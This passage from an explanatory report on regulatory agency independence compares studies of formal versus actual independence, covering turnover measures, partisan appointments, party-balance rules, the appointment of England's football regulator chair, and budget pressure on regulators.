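| Presidential instead of mixed system of government | 20 points lower |
| One unit higher on the World Bank's rule of law index | 1.4 points higher (not significant) |
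| One more veto player | 0.5 points higher (not significant) |

Income per person made no significant difference either. The result for presidential systems is fragile because it was significant only at the 10% level and depends on a database that classes Poland as presidential, although a prime minister leads its government.

Joining the European Union may explain part of the result for political rights. The sample included new members such as Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had free elections and also had to adopt European rules requiring independent telecom regulators. Turkmenistan, Tajikistan and Azerbaijan had neither free elections nor that requirement. With 36 countries, it is hard to separate the effect of democracy from that of joining the EU.

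Unan presents the results on rule of law and veto players as contrary to research on rich countries, but the contrast on the rule of law is less sharp than it seems. Hanretty and Koop found that stronger rule of law went with greater actual independence in Europe, whereas Unan measured formal independence. A government that ignores the courts can still write a protective statute, perhaps to please foreign lenders. Unan's estimate is also imprecise. The reported significance level implies that one more unit on the rule of law index could go with anywhere from about 9 points less formal independence to 12 points more, so a substantial effect remains possible.

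Evidence on actual independence in poorer countries comes mainly from turnover. In 2010, Jordana and Ramió compared regulators in Latin America and Western Europe. Unan reports that they used measures related to turnover and concluded that the Latin American regulators were less independent on average. The gap matched the difference in the rule of law between the two regions, which is consistent with the European findings. But Latin America also has more presidential systems and lower incomes, and a comparison of two regions cannot show which difference matters. Jordana and Ramió emphasised legislatures, arguing that a regulator in a presidential system has almost no protection if the legislature is weak.

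Unan's result on veto players is easier to compare with Gilardi's. Gilardi found that Western European countries with more veto players tended to have regulators with less formal independence, while Unan found no clear relationship in either direction. In Latin America, Jordana and Levi-Faur found that countries with many veto players were more likely to create independent regulators. The European pattern is therefore a poor basis for predicting how much legal protection a regulator will get elsewhere.

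### When governments weaken the law itself

Unan also followed the telecom regulators of Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Tunisia from 2006 to 2015. All four countries had agreements with the European Union that offered financial help in return for reforms, including politically independent telecom regulation.

Egypt's regulator had formal autonomy in its decisions until 2012. From 2013, after two years of political upheaval, the sector minister had to approve them. Tunisia's regulator lost its formal autonomy in 2011, the year of the country's revolution, but regained it a year later. Unan argues that governments facing political uncertainty took control of a sector that had become politically important.

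That explanation fits well with Egypt, where the authorities had also ordered telephone companies to suspend services during the protests of January 2011. But Egypt's political rights rating improved slightly in the year the regulator lost its autonomy. So the strongest pattern in the comparison of 36 countries, that freer countries have better-protected regulators, did not predict when this government would remove its regulator's protection.

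Morocco's case is less certain. The ITU recorded its regulator as autonomous in 2006, not autonomous in 2007 and autonomous again from 2008, without giving a reason. Unan suggests that a reorganisation may have allowed political interference. Or a different official may have filled in the questionnaire and understood the question differently. A one-year change in the record is weak evidence that the law changed, unless someone can find the relevant legislation.

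Governments elsewhere also took powers away from their regulators, gave them back or granted new ones. Ukraine's regulator lost its enforcement power in 2010 and regained it in 2011. In 2014 Romania and Poland left their regulators able to impose fines but not to suspend or revoke licences. Mongolia gave its regulator enforcement power in 2008, and South Africa's regulator gained autonomy in its decisions in 2014.

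These reversals challenge an influential 1989 argument by the American political scientists McCubbins, Noll and Weingast. They reasoned that politicians can't easily rewrite an agency's law to punish it, because the coalition that passed the law would not agree on how to change it. The argument depends on having several veto players. Without them, a regulator may lose its legal safeguards when it most needs them.

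The trend was different in the European Union. Unan reports Guidi's finding that the formal independence of regulators there had generally risen over time and that countries had become more alike. The reversals elsewhere also cast doubt on the Latin American electricity study's assumption that an agency's governance stays the same after its creation.

In Jordan the law did not change in this way, and the ITU recorded the telecom regulator as autonomous throughout the period. But the regulator's head resigned in March 2009, complaining of political interference and a lack of independence.

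## What predicts real independence

Two studies of Western European regulators seem to conflict on how far legal protection explains independence in practice. Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, compared 16 agencies and concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Hanretty and Koop later compared 87 agencies and concluded that formal independence was an important determinant of actual independence. Both studies found that veto players help protect regulators, but their findings differ on whether regulators become more independent with age.

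### Maggetti's 16 agencies

The 16 agencies came from ten countries and regulated finance, telecommunications or competition. Maggetti considered an agency independent in practice if it formed its own preferences and could act on them without outside restrictions.

Gilardi and Maggetti list the signs Maggetti looked for in an agency's dealings with politicians, including how often people moved between politics and the agency, how often the two sides were in contact, how much politicians influenced the agency's budget and organisation, and whether its leaders had party ties. He placed each agency on an ordinal scale, which ranks agencies without assuming equal steps between ranks.

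He then used fuzzy-set analysis, a method for finding which conditions, alone or in combination, go with an outcome. A condition is necessary if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always occurs when it is present. Fuzzy sets allow an agency to meet a condition partly, so one with fairly strong legal protection might score 0.7 for "strong law". A condition is then necessary if no agency scores higher on the outcome than on the condition, and sufficient if no agency scores lower.

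Four invented agencies show how this works:

| Agency | Strong law | Many veto players | Long established | Independent in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A strong law is not sufficient for independence here, because agency B scores 0.9 for its law but only 0.3 for independence. It is not necessary either, because agency C is highly independent with a weak law. A strong law combined with many veto players is sufficient. Both conditions have to be present, so an agency's score for the combination is the lower of its two scores. The combined scores are 0.8, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and none is higher than that agency's independence score. Being long established is also sufficient, so these agencies have two routes to independence. Real data rarely fit this neatly, and researchers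 usually tolerate small exceptions.

Maggetti's results were similar to this example. Gilardi and Maggetti report that agencies tended to be more independent of politicians if they were older, or if they had high formal independence in a political system with several veto players. They explain the second pattern by saying that politicians who disagree with one another find it harder to sway a regulator. Irion and Ledger, citing an earlier version of the study, describe two kinds of highly independent agency: new ones with very strong legal protection, as in telecommunications, and mature ones that had gradually become autonomous, as in banking and finance.

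A strong statute still mattered because it was part of one route to independence, even though it was not enough by itself and older agencies could be independent without one.

The third factor, membership of European networks of regulators, seems to matter mainly for independence from industry. Gilardi and Maggetti found that the agencies most independent of the firms they regulated were very active in these networks, which gave them information, expertise and potential allies. Irion and Ledger, however, list the networks among factors that researchers have cited but not proven.

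The main weakness is the small number of cases. Maggetti studied 16 agencies and considered five conditions: law, age, veto players, networks, and whether the country's economy relies on close coordination between firms. Even if each condition can only be high or low, they can combine in 32 ways, so at least half of the combinations have no example. A conclusion about any of the others may depend on one or two regulators.

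### The regression on 87 agencies

Hanretty and Koop covered 17 countries and added regulators of energy, medicines, food safety and the environment. They measured actual independence with the score they built from turnover and political vulnerability, on which the average agency scores 1. They used a multilevel regression, which gives each country its own starting level. This helps because agencies in the same country share the same politicians, so the 87 agencies are not unrelated pieces of evidence.

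Their simpler model, which leaves out most of the variables that made no clear difference, is

yᵢ = α + 1.047Fᵢ + 1.226Rᵢ + 0.200Vᵢ + uᵢ + εᵢ

where F is the agency's formal independence, R is the country's score on the World Bank's rule of law index and V is its number of veto players. The constant α is −1.852, u is the adjustment for the agency's country and ε is random error.

The three coefficients are not directly comparable, because one more veto player is a common difference between countries while one more unit of formal independence is the whole distance from the weakest statute to the strongest. Multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of its variable shows the effect of a typical difference:

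| Factor | Standard deviation | Effect on actual independence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal independence | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.08 to 0.38 |
| Rule of law | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.34 to 0.64 |
| Veto players | 1.40 | 0.28 | 0.12 to 0.44 |

The rule of law has about twice the effect of formal independence. One standard deviation in the rule of law is roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom. The order of formal independence and veto players is less certain, because their effects are almost equal, at about 0.25 and 0.24, in the fuller model, which includes four more variables.

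Hanretty and Koop also ran the regression on turnover and political vulnerability separately, which makes it easier to see what an effect of 0.23 means. For an average agency, one standard deviation more formal independence is associated with a rise in the typical head's tenure from about 5.3 years to 5.9, and a fall in the share of government changes followed by a new head from 9% to 5%. The tenure result is significant only at the 10% level. These are useful gains, but Hanretty and Koop call the statute's effect "only modest" and warn against expecting major changes from adding protective clauses.

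Formal independence remained significant when they checked the result with Gilardi's original scores instead of their own, and when they limited the data on agency heads to the 20 years from 1990. But when they counted departures within nine or 12 months of a change of government, instead of six, the p-value for formal independence rose slightly above 0.10. This means that if the statute had no effect, an association at least that strong would appear by chance in more than one sample in ten.

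The statute may still have an effect despite the weaker results with wider windows, because a longer window includes more coincidental departures. At the average turnover rate, a routine departure will follow about 17% of government changes within a year, compared with 9% within six months. But there is no theoretical reason to expect a government to remove an unwanted regulator within six months or not at all, so a finding that is clear with a six-month window and doubtful with a nine-month one is weaker than its significance level suggests.

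### Factors with no clear effect

Political salience, meaning how much politicians care about a policy area, had no significant effect in any of the models. This is surprising, because a minister has more reason to control an agency whose decisions could cost votes. Hanretty and Koop cite a study of Norwegian agencies by Egeberg and Trondal in which salience did affect how much attention officials paid to political signals.

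The way salience was measured may explain the difference. Hanretty and Koop gave each regulator the salience score of the ministry it was linked to, using data published in 1992, so a food safety regulator has the same score in a quiet year as during a scandal. This test can show that regulators under important ministries are not generally less independent, but not what happens when an agency's work suddenly becomes the main political issue in the country.

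Agency age was not significant either, which seems to contradict Maggetti. Hanretty and Koop dropped it from the published models, noting that their data do not allow a proper test. They have one score for each agency's whole life, so an agency that was weak for 20 years and independent for the next 20 gets an average of the two. To see whether agencies become more independent over time, a researcher would have to score each one at several dates.

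Regulators in more populous countries seemed to be more independent, possibly because politicians and regulators in small countries are more likely to know one another. But Hanretty and Koop suspect this result is an artefact, because adding population to the simpler model left no variation between countries for the country adjustments to explain.

### Why the simple correlation is almost zero

Without controlling for other factors, the correlation between formal and actual independence across the 87 agencies is only 0.03. If nothing is known about a regulator's country, knowing how well the law protects the regulator is almost no help in predicting whether it is independent in practice.

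The law appears to matter only after the model takes account of the country. The coefficients can be used to predict scores for four invented regulators, two in each of two countries:

| Regulator | Formal independence | Rule of law | Veto players | Predicted actual independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern food regulator | 0.2 | 1.9 | 4 | 1.49 |
| Northern energy regulator | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4 | 1.70 |
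| Southern food regulator | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.65 |
| Southern energy regulator | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.86 |

Within each country, the regulator with the stronger statute is more independent. But both southern regulators have stronger statutes than either northern one and are still less independent, because the southern country has a weaker rule of law and fewer veto players. If researchers compared all four regulators without accounting for country, they would conclude that legal protection reduces independence.

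A milder version of this must be happening among the real agencies. A positive effect can disappear from the simple correlation in this way only if better-protected regulators tend to be in countries with less favourable conditions. This is consistent with Gilardi's finding that Western European governments with fewer veto players gave their regulators more formal independence.

This explanation is plausible, but it makes the result depend heavily on the control variables. The rule of law and the number of veto players vary mainly between countries, and the study covers only 17. If Hanretty and Koop measured either one badly, or left out another national characteristic that affects regulators, the estimated effect of the statute could change noticeably. With a correlation of 0.03, a strong statute is also no evidence that a regulator is independent unless one knows a good deal about the country.

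### Making a Greek regulator as independent as a German one

Hanretty and Koop illustrate the size of the effects by asking what Greece would have to change for its financial regulator to score as high as Germany's. On their scale, Germany's BaFin scores almost 2.25 units higher than Greece's Hellenic Capital Market Commission, where a new government replaced the whole board in 2004.

No statute could close the gap. The weakest law in the data has a formal independence score of 0 and the strongest has a score of 0.99, so replacing the weakest with the strongest would add 1.047 × 0.99, or about 1.04 units. That is less than half of the gap, and the Greek commission could gain that much only if it started with no legal protection.

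The other factors are not enough by themselves either. Moving from the lowest rule of law score among the 17 countries to the highest would add about 1.62 units. Moving from one veto player to the highest number, just over six, would add about 1.03. Hanretty and Koop calculate that Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and give the commission the third-highest formal independence in the data. Parliament could pass the statute in a few months, but nobody knows how to give a country Norway's rule of law, and doing so would probably take decades.

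Hanretty and Koop are still optimistic, because reformers can change statutes. Their optimism is reasonable if the aim is to make a regulator somewhat more independent, but it does not mean that a country can copy the statute of an admired foreign regulator and get the same behaviour. Germany's statute was not especially strong anyway, since Gilardi and Maggetti consider BaFin more independent in practice than on paper.

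The gap of 2.25 units is only a rough measure. If the Greek commission's head had kept the job after the 2004 change of government, the commission's political vulnerability would have been zero instead of 0.20. This would have raised its score by about 0.71, even without counting the longer tenure. BaFin opened only in 2002, so unless the data include the bodies it replaced, its score depends on very few heads and elections. The model's averages are more reliable than a comparison between any two agencies.

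### How both studies can be right

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. Gilardi and Maggetti also ran an ordinary regression on the 16 agencies, with independence from politicians as the outcome. The coefficient on formal independence was positive but far from significant (0.37, with a standard error of 0.43). Formal independence explained only 5% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22.

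In Hanretty and Koop's model, a regulator one standard deviation above average in formal independence is about 0.28 standard deviations above average in actual independence. That is close to the 0.22 for Maggetti's 16 agencies. With so few agencies, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant at the 5% level, so Maggetti's sample was too small for an ordinary regression to detect an effect of the size Hanretty and Koop later found.

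The comparison is imperfect because their estimate controls for the rule of law and veto players, while the correlation of 0.22 does not. But Maggetti's choice of countries partly made up for this. Apart from Italy, his ten countries were all in northern or central Europe, and most had a strong rule of law. Because the regulators worked in fairly similar conditions, differences between countries were less likely to obscure the effect of the statute. That similarity also meant he could hardly have found out how much the rule of law matters.

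His 16 agencies also had fairly similar statutes. Most of their formal independence scores lay between about 0.4 and 0.7, while Hanretty and Koop's sample included food and environmental regulators with almost no legal protection. A study of agencies with similar legal protection might find that it has little to do with actual independence, even if it matters a great deal across a wider range of agencies. The difference between weak and moderate protection may matter more than the difference between moderate and strong.

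The two studies also measure actual independence differently. Hanretty and Koop use turnover, which reflects whether a head kept the job. Maggetti's measure includes contacts, party ties and influence over the budget, which can change without anyone leaving. A statute with a fixed term and removal protection might well keep heads in office longer but have little effect on how often the minister contacts them. If so, legal protection would look more useful in Hanretty and Koop's data than in Maggetti's, and both results would be accurate.

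Their methods also test for different relationships. Regression estimates how much the average outcome changes with the law, while fuzzy-set analysis tests whether a condition is necessary or sufficient for an outcome. Seat belts reduce deaths in car crashes, but wearing one is neither necessary nor sufficient for surviving a crash. Legal protection could likewise make regulators more independent on average, even though some well-protected regulators obey ministers and some poorly protected ones do not.

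One disagreement remains, over whether a statute's effect depends on the number of veto players. Hanretty and Koop's model adds the two effects, so a stronger statute raises independence by the same amount whether changing it takes the consent of one party or four. Maggetti found that the two worked in combination. If he is right, the regression's average effect understates what statutes do in countries with many veto players and overstates it in those with few. Statutes would then have the least effect in countries with few veto players, which tend to have the strongest statutes.

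Ennser-Jedenastik's results on agency heads with ties to the opposition also suggest that an average can hide important differences. Neither study establishes how law and politics combine to affect actual independence, and the data on 87 agencies in 17 countries may be too limited to do so. The samples come from established democracies. Hanretty and Koop expect the rule of law to matter in newer democracies too, but the evidence from middle-income countries is thinner.

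### The same dispute about courts

Researchers who study judges have had a similar disagreement. Some, including Hayo and Voigt in 2007, attributed the actual independence of courts to the legal rules. Others found no relationship between the two.

James Melton and Tom Ginsburg tried to resolve this in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (2014), using a larger dataset. They argued that one legal protection may be useless without another to support it. For example, making judges hard to dismiss does little if the government can fill every vacancy with its supporters, and so does a neutral selection process if the government can dismiss the judges it dislikes. They found that the rules on selecting and removing judges were the only legal protections that improved independence in practice, and that these rules worked in combination.

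This is close to Maggetti's reasoning, except that it combines clauses of the law with each other instead of combining law with politics. It also suggests a problem with indices of formal independence. Adding up clauses, or inferring a single underlying trait from them, assumes that any two protections are better than one. If only certain pairs of clauses work, an agency could have a high total score and still lack the pair it needs.

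Hanretty and Koop's measure of regulators' formal independence leaves out the method of appointment. The evidence on selection from courts is a reason to test the effect of appointment separately. But courts usually decide disputes that others bring to them, while a regulator can choose whom to investigate, and ministers may have more reason to want a say in that choice.

### Do better-protected competition authorities do better work?

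In *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, Koop and Hanretty later studied whether legal protection improves a regulator's work. They looked at competition authorities, which investigate cartels and mergers, in 30 OECD countries from 2005 to 2014. They scored the statutes with a latent trait model and counted an authority as a new case whenever its statute changed. This gave them 46 cases, with 315 yearly observations in total.

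The measure of quality is the rating of one to five stars that a trade publication, the *Global Competition Review*, gives competition authorities each year. The ratings are based on a survey of people who deal with the authorities, mostly lawyers and economists, and on the editors' judgement. They are meant to reflect how well an authority investigates and reasons, not how competitive the economy is.

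Authorities with more formal independence had better ratings. The coefficient was between 0.66 and 0.97 and was significant in every model. A coefficient of 0.7 means that if an authority has a 50% chance of getting at least four stars, one more unit of formal independence raises the chance to about 76%. One unit is the difference between the statutes of Hungary's competition authority (0.52) and the US Federal Trade Commission (1.52).

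Larger staffs, wider powers and a more effective government also went with better ratings. The authority's experience did not, which again gives no support to the idea that regulators improve with age. European Union membership had a positive effect that was close to the threshold of significance. This fits Maggetti's view that European networks help, although membership also brings many other things, including laws that can restrain a government from interfering.

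Some of the individual scores are a long way from the average pattern:

| Authority | Formal independence | Stars, from first rating to last |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (2004–2014) | −1.44 | 4 to 5 |
| United States, Federal Trade Commission (2004–2014) | 1.52 | 4.5 to 5 |
| Turkey (2011–2014) | 1.48 | 2.5 to 3 |
| Mexico (2013–2014) | 2.17 | 3 to 3 |
| Greece (2004–2011) | 0.08 | 2 to 2.5 |
| Greece (2012–2014) | 1.25 | 3 to 3.5 |

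Germany's cartel office had a top rating despite having one of the weaker statutes in the data, while Mexico's authority had the strongest statute but an ordinary rating. Greece is a more encouraging case, since its authority's rating was higher after a reform strengthened its legal protection. But the rating had begun to rise before the reform, and Greece was changing much else in those years.

Koop and Hanretty warn that their findings "do not automatically translate to de facto independence". They measured legal independence and the quality of the work, but not whether politicians interfered. Legal independence might improve the work by keeping ministers out, or by letting an authority hire outside experts and build up knowledge. The lawyers and economists surveyed may also have given higher ratings to authorities with a reputation for independence because they expect good work from them.

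Duties to report to politicians did not improve the ratings. In most of the models, authorities with more of these duties did slightly worse. Koop and Hanretty suggest that annual plans and reports may take up staff time, or that authorities may try to please the politicians who will read them. They limit this finding to the routine requirements they measured.

*The Impact of Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Guidi, 2015) found no such benefit in economic results. Among competition authorities in EU countries between 1993 and 2009, formal independence had no significant effect on foreign investment or consumer prices. More foreign investors should have come if they trusted an independent authority not to favour domestic firms, and stronger competition should have kept prices down.

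The two results are compatible. An authority can investigate cartels more carefully without visibly affecting national prices, which also depend on wages, taxes and energy costs. Guidi also counted countries with no separate authority as having zero independence, while Koop and Hanretty left them out. His test is closer to what governments promise when they create these agencies, but it is less likely to detect a small improvement.

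Actual independence does not guarantee good results either. Gilardi and Maggetti describe Britain's Financial Services Authority as independent in law and in practice, with important powers and more than 2,500 staff. Critics blamed its light-touch approach for failing to prevent the financial crisis that began in 2008, and the government decided to break it up.

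## Appointing allies to agencies that cannot be commanded

A statute can forbid ministers to instruct a regulator, but someone still has to appoint its head. When the head of Portugal's energy regulator resigned over the 2006 price cap, the government picked a successor who had been a junior minister in the governing party's earlier cabinets. A government that appoints someone who shares its views may not need to give orders.

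### Why independence makes the choice of head matter more

Under the ally principle, politicians give more freedom to agents who share their goals. Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) reverses this reasoning in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, arguing that politicians have more to gain from putting an ally in charge of an agency when the law already gives it a lot of discretion.

Suppose a minister wants electricity tariffs to rise by 4%, and the best outside candidate for regulator would raise them by 10%. If the minister can overrule the regulator, tariffs rise by 4% whoever has the job. If the minister can move the decision only halfway, they rise by 7%, and if the regulator decides alone, they rise by 10%. Appointing someone who also prefers 4% therefore makes the most difference when the regulator is fully independent. However, investors may then stop believing in the regulator's independence.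 A minister is more likely to accept that risk when the appointment would make a large difference to tariffs.

Ennser-Jedenastik also gives reasons why legal protection might reduce partisan appointments. The law may divide the power of appointment among several bodies, which makes it harder to appoint a partisan. It may also signal that interference is illegitimate, and a government raising money by privatising a telephone company has good reason not to alarm investors by interfering.

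### What the appointments show

To find out which effect is stronger, he identified 786 people appointed to run more than 100 regulators in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. They were chief executives, deputies, and members of boards that run agencies collectively. He counted people as government allies if they had ties to a party in office when they were appointed. As in his study of how long agency heads last, he looked for signs of party ties such as having held political office. He relied on a media reputation for being close to a party in only a handful of cases, and reclassifying them did not change the results.

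Allies took half of the posts in Austria (where the figure covers only 18 posts), 41% in France, 27% in Portugal and 12% in the United Kingdom, but none in Denmark or Finland. In an interview with the Austrian research funder FWF, Ennser-Jedenastik cited Theodor Thanner, who had worked for several ministers from the Austrian People's Party before becoming head of the competition authority.

He measured formal independence on a scale from 0 to 100, using the parts of Gilardi's index that cover the agency head and the board. In the least independent fifth of cases, 14% of appointees were government allies. The share was 20%, 22% and 21% in the next three fifths, and 35% in the most independent. Most of the increase is at the two ends of the scale.

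The pattern remained when he controlled for the agency's size and age, the type of post, the rule of law and veto players, using the 684 appointees with complete data. For a typical post, the estimated probability that the appointee was an ally rose from 3% at an agency with no formal independence to 28% at one with the strongest law. Each extra point of independence multiplied the odds (the probability that an appointee is an ally divided by the probability that they are not) by 1.029. Over the 87 points between the weakest and strongest laws, the odds rose about 12.5 times, from 0.031 to 0.39. These estimates allowed for differences between sectors. A version that allowed for differences between countries put the probability under the strongest law at 26%.

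The odds that an appointee was a government ally were 2.7 to 3 times higher for the chief executive's post. If the effects multiply as the model assumes, a new chief executive at an agency with the most legal independence would have about an even chance of being an ally. The number of veto players made no clear difference to the odds, although having more of them seems to protect regulators once they are in office.

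### Does independence cause the political appointments?

Patronage may be a cause of legal independence instead of its result, because countries where parties routinely hand out public jobs may need stronger laws to convince investors. Ennser-Jedenastik replies that the pattern also appears among agencies within the same country. He adds that patronage is largely a national habit, since more than 60% of the variation in a dataset covering nine policy sectors in 15 countries was between countries, but that leaves a good deal of variation within countries. He also controlled for country and sector in separate models. Neither model would fully account for a country that wrote a strong energy law because its parties had long controlled the energy industry.

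Part of the pattern may come from the independence score itself, because Gilardi's index rewards appointment by parliament, which can produce partisan boards.

Some party ties never become public, so the data miss them. Ennser-Jedenastik answers that his national figures have a correlation of 0.71 with those of earlier research on patronage, and that people who keep their ties quiet are probably less attached to the party. The missing ties would matter more if ties were easier to discover at independent agencies, some of which get a lot of press coverage. He accepts that this kind of data can hardly ever establish a cause, but the findings cast doubt on the idea that legal independence keeps partisans out.

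Ennser-Jedenastik's earlier data on about 300 agency heads fit the theory less well. Government allies were 20% of heads at agencies with low independence, 29% at those with medium independence and 23% at those with high independence. He found no significant relationship with independence, even when he counted ties to any party. This is a problem for the theory, which predicts the clearest pattern for agency heads, who hold the most powerful post. He concluded at the time that governments were not using appointments on a large scale to make up for lost influence.

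The two results conflict less than they seem. The earlier comparison used three groups instead of five and did not adjust for differences between countries. Splitting the larger dataset into thirds would reduce its increase from 21 percentage points to about 13, and with roughly 100 heads in each group, a difference of that size could just about go undetected by chance. Still, the evidence is weaker for heads than for senior posts as a whole. A survey of senior executives in 18 European countries also found no sign that politicians used political appointments to make up for greater autonomy, although it covered ministries and agencies of every kind, not just regulators.

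Central banks offer a better test, because researchers can compare appointments at the same bank before and after a reform. In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025) studied 317 governor appointments in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They scored each one using the governor's ties to the government, international press coverage and a survey of academic economists. Stronger laws did not bring more independent governors, and once a bank had gained control of monetary policy, stronger legal protection for its governor went with more political appointments.

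A lasting national habit of patronage cannot explain this, because the comparison is within countries. Greater press attention to more powerful banks cannot explain it either, because the pattern also appeared in the governors' biographies. However, countries often introduced several reforms together, so the study cannot show which reform led governments to look for allies.

### An ally need not be obedient

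An appointee who belongs to the minister's party may still defy the minister. Ennser-Jedenastik does not assume that political appointees are less competent, and he leaves open whether they change regulatory decisions.

Ioannidou and colleagues asked the economists they surveyed whether each governor had seemed independent when appointed and whether, in hindsight, the governor had been independent in office. Governors who had seemed less independent when appointed were also rated less independent in office. But the same people answered both questions, so their view of the appointment may have influenced how they judged the governor's conduct. Investors' reactions are less subjective. Government bonds returned 0.12% more over the 11 days around an announcement if the appointee was one standard deviation more independent. This suggests that investors expected political ties to matter, though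 it doesn't show what the governors went on to do.

An ally may also sincerely agree with the minister. Under Hanretty and Koop's definition, that ally would count as independent even if every decision pleased the government. This kind of independence would do little to protect an investor who was relying on the regulator to resist the government when it mattered.

### Why turnover can miss an ally

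Suppose a party governs for 12 years and appoints two allies to head an agency, one after the other, each of whom serves a full six-year term. The turnover rate is 1/6, or 0.17, and political vulnerability is zero because neither handover falls within six months of an election. The agency scores about 1.4 on Hanretty and Koop's scale, well above the average of 1, even though the party chose both heads for their loyalty.

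Ennser-Jedenastik's research on the survival of agency heads suggests that if the opposition then wins, a strong law will protect the second ally from the new government. The same agency could comply with one government and be independent of the next without any change in its statute or head.

Turnover data do reveal some political appointments. Ioannidou and colleagues found that central bank governors whose appointments were one standard deviation more independent had a 32% lower risk of leaving early. Among the heads of European regulators, however, ties to the government made no such difference to early departures.

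Vuletin and Zhu (2011), in *Replacing a "Disobedient" Central Bank Governor with a "Docile" One*, distinguish the early removal of a governor who challenges the government from the choice of an ally as the replacement. The turnover rate combines these two events. Identifying allies requires biographies as well as dates. The distinction also helps explain how legal independence can be associated with longer tenures in Hanretty and Koop's data and with more partisan appointments in Ennser-Jedenastik's.

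### Staggered terms and party balance

Staggered terms limit how many members of a board one government can choose at a time. On a five-member commission where one five-year term ends each year, a new government needs three years to appoint a majority, but one that stays in office for five years will choose every member. Staggering therefore works best where parties alternate in power, though direct evidence of its effect on regulators is hard to find.

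There is more evidence on party-balance rules, which apply to more than half of the multimember agencies in the US federal government. These rules usually limit any one party to a bare majority. Critics have long suspected that presidents evade them by choosing members of the other party who share their views. Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance With Bite*, tested this with 578 appointees to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014. They used campaign donations to estimate each person's ideology on a scale from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative), then compared appointees from the president's party with those from the other party.

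| President | Average ideological gap between the two groups |
|---|---|
| Carter (1979–1980 only) | 0.80 |
| Reagan | 0.80 |
| George H. W. Bush | 1.01 |
| Clinton | 1.62 |
| George W. Bush | 1.70 |
| Obama (2009–2014 only) | 1.92 |

Partisan balance rules have forced presidents to appoint people who disagree with them, especially since the 1990s. Feinstein and Hemel give an example in *Partisan Balance Requirements From Carter to Obama (and Trump)*: in 2017, President Trump nominated Richard Glick, a lawyer for Senate Democrats, to the federal energy commission. They think the main reason for the change is that liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats have become rare. Pressure from senators seems to have mattered less, because these appointees' views were no further from the president's when his opponents controlled the Senate. The rules may do little in countries where party membership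 is a poor guide to a person's views.

Party balance also lets a new government gain control sooner. If it inherits a commission split three to two against it, it needs only one of the three opposing seats to fall vacant. With one term ending each year, that takes a year and a half on average, compared with three years if its predecessor had filled all five seats. The rule guarantees the other party some seats but still lets each government gain a majority.

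Feinstein and Hemel do not show that mixed commissions make better decisions. Common Cause's *‘Partisan balance’ requirements on state commissions ignored, sidestepped* reports that officials in Nebraska have disregarded the rules. A cap on one party's seats also does not require a president to fill the others, so dismissals have left some federal commissions with members of only one party.

### Selection panels

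In Britain, a panel interviews candidates for many public posts and gives the minister a list of those it considers suitable. The minister can choose any of them or rerun the competition. These rules may partly explain Britain's low share of government allies, but Denmark and Finland had none, so national habits could explain it just as well.

The choice of a chair for England's new football regulator shows how a minister can get round a selection panel. *The Appointment of the Chair of the Independent Football Regulator (IFR) 2024/25* (2025), by the Commissioner for Public Appointments, reports that the panel interviewed ten people in December 2024 and found three suitable. The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, met all three but chose none. Her department then considered other names, including David Kogan, a donor to the governing Labour Party whom political advisers had put forward. He had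 withdrawn his application in November, but the department reinstated it on the recommendation of the prime minister's office. The panel interviewed him on the morning of 17 April 2025 and rated him the strongest candidate, and Nandy selected him that afternoon.

The commissioner found three breaches of the appointments code. Nandy had not declared that Kogan gave £2,900 to her 2020 leadership campaign, the panel had not discussed those donations with him, and the department's announcement left out his political activity. The commissioner accepted that Nandy had not known about the donations when she chose Kogan, and made no finding about Kogan's suitability. Markson (2025) reports in *Football regulator appointment process was ‘worst ever’* that the commissioner later called the process the worst he had seen in four years in the role.

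The culture department, DCMS, had confirmed the appointment before the findings came out. According to City AM's *Hire process for Kogan to Independent Football Regulator like ‘mafia appointment’*, Kogan says he has since ended all connections with Labour. He may well prove independent in office. The panel's approval shows that it considered him qualified, but it could not make the minister choose from the original list. The commissioner says he would have advised against reinstating the application if anyone had consulted him.

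### Pressure from outside

Outside pressure may restrain governments more than domestic appointment rules do. Ioannidou and colleagues found that the link between stronger legal protection and political appointments weakened while a country was trying to join the European Union or borrowing under an International Monetary Fund programme. Governments in that position have something to lose if foreign officials object to their choice, but the pressure may fade once the country joins or the programme ends.

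## Pressure through budgets and staffing

A new government may inherit an agency head who has years left to serve and is legally protected from dismissal, but it may still control the agency's budget, staff numbers and pay. If it cuts them, the head keeps the job but may no longer have enough staff to investigate a large company or enough money to defend a decision in court. A formal independence score is unlikely to reflect this risk, because such scores give little weight to budget clauses.

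### How a budget restrains an agency

Suppose a regulator has 200 staff and a budget of €20 million. Salaries take €16 million, rent and computers take €2 million, and outside experts and court cases take the other €2 million. The government gives the agency the same €20 million each year while wages and prices rise by 4% a year.

In the first year, salaries and running costs rise to €18.72 million, which leaves €1.28 million for experts and court cases. In the second year only €0.53 million is left, and in the third the budget no longer covers those costs. Ministers can truthfully say that they never cut the budget, but within two years the agency has lost almost three-quarters of the money for experts and court cases that it needs to take on a company with good lawyers.

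Most of the regulators in the OECD's survey had annual budgets, which give politicians regular chances to apply this pressure. An agency funded year by year can't be sure it will have the money to finish a three-year investigation.

A hiring cap can weaken an agency even if its budget is generous. If an agency with 200 staff loses 10% of them each year and the government forbids replacements, 146 remain after three years. The agency doesn't choose who leaves, and the people with the best offers elsewhere are often the ones it most needs. A ceiling on pay has a similar effect, especially in finance and telecommunications, where the regulated companies can hire away the regulator's specialists. Governments often impose such limits on the whole public sector without considering regulators.

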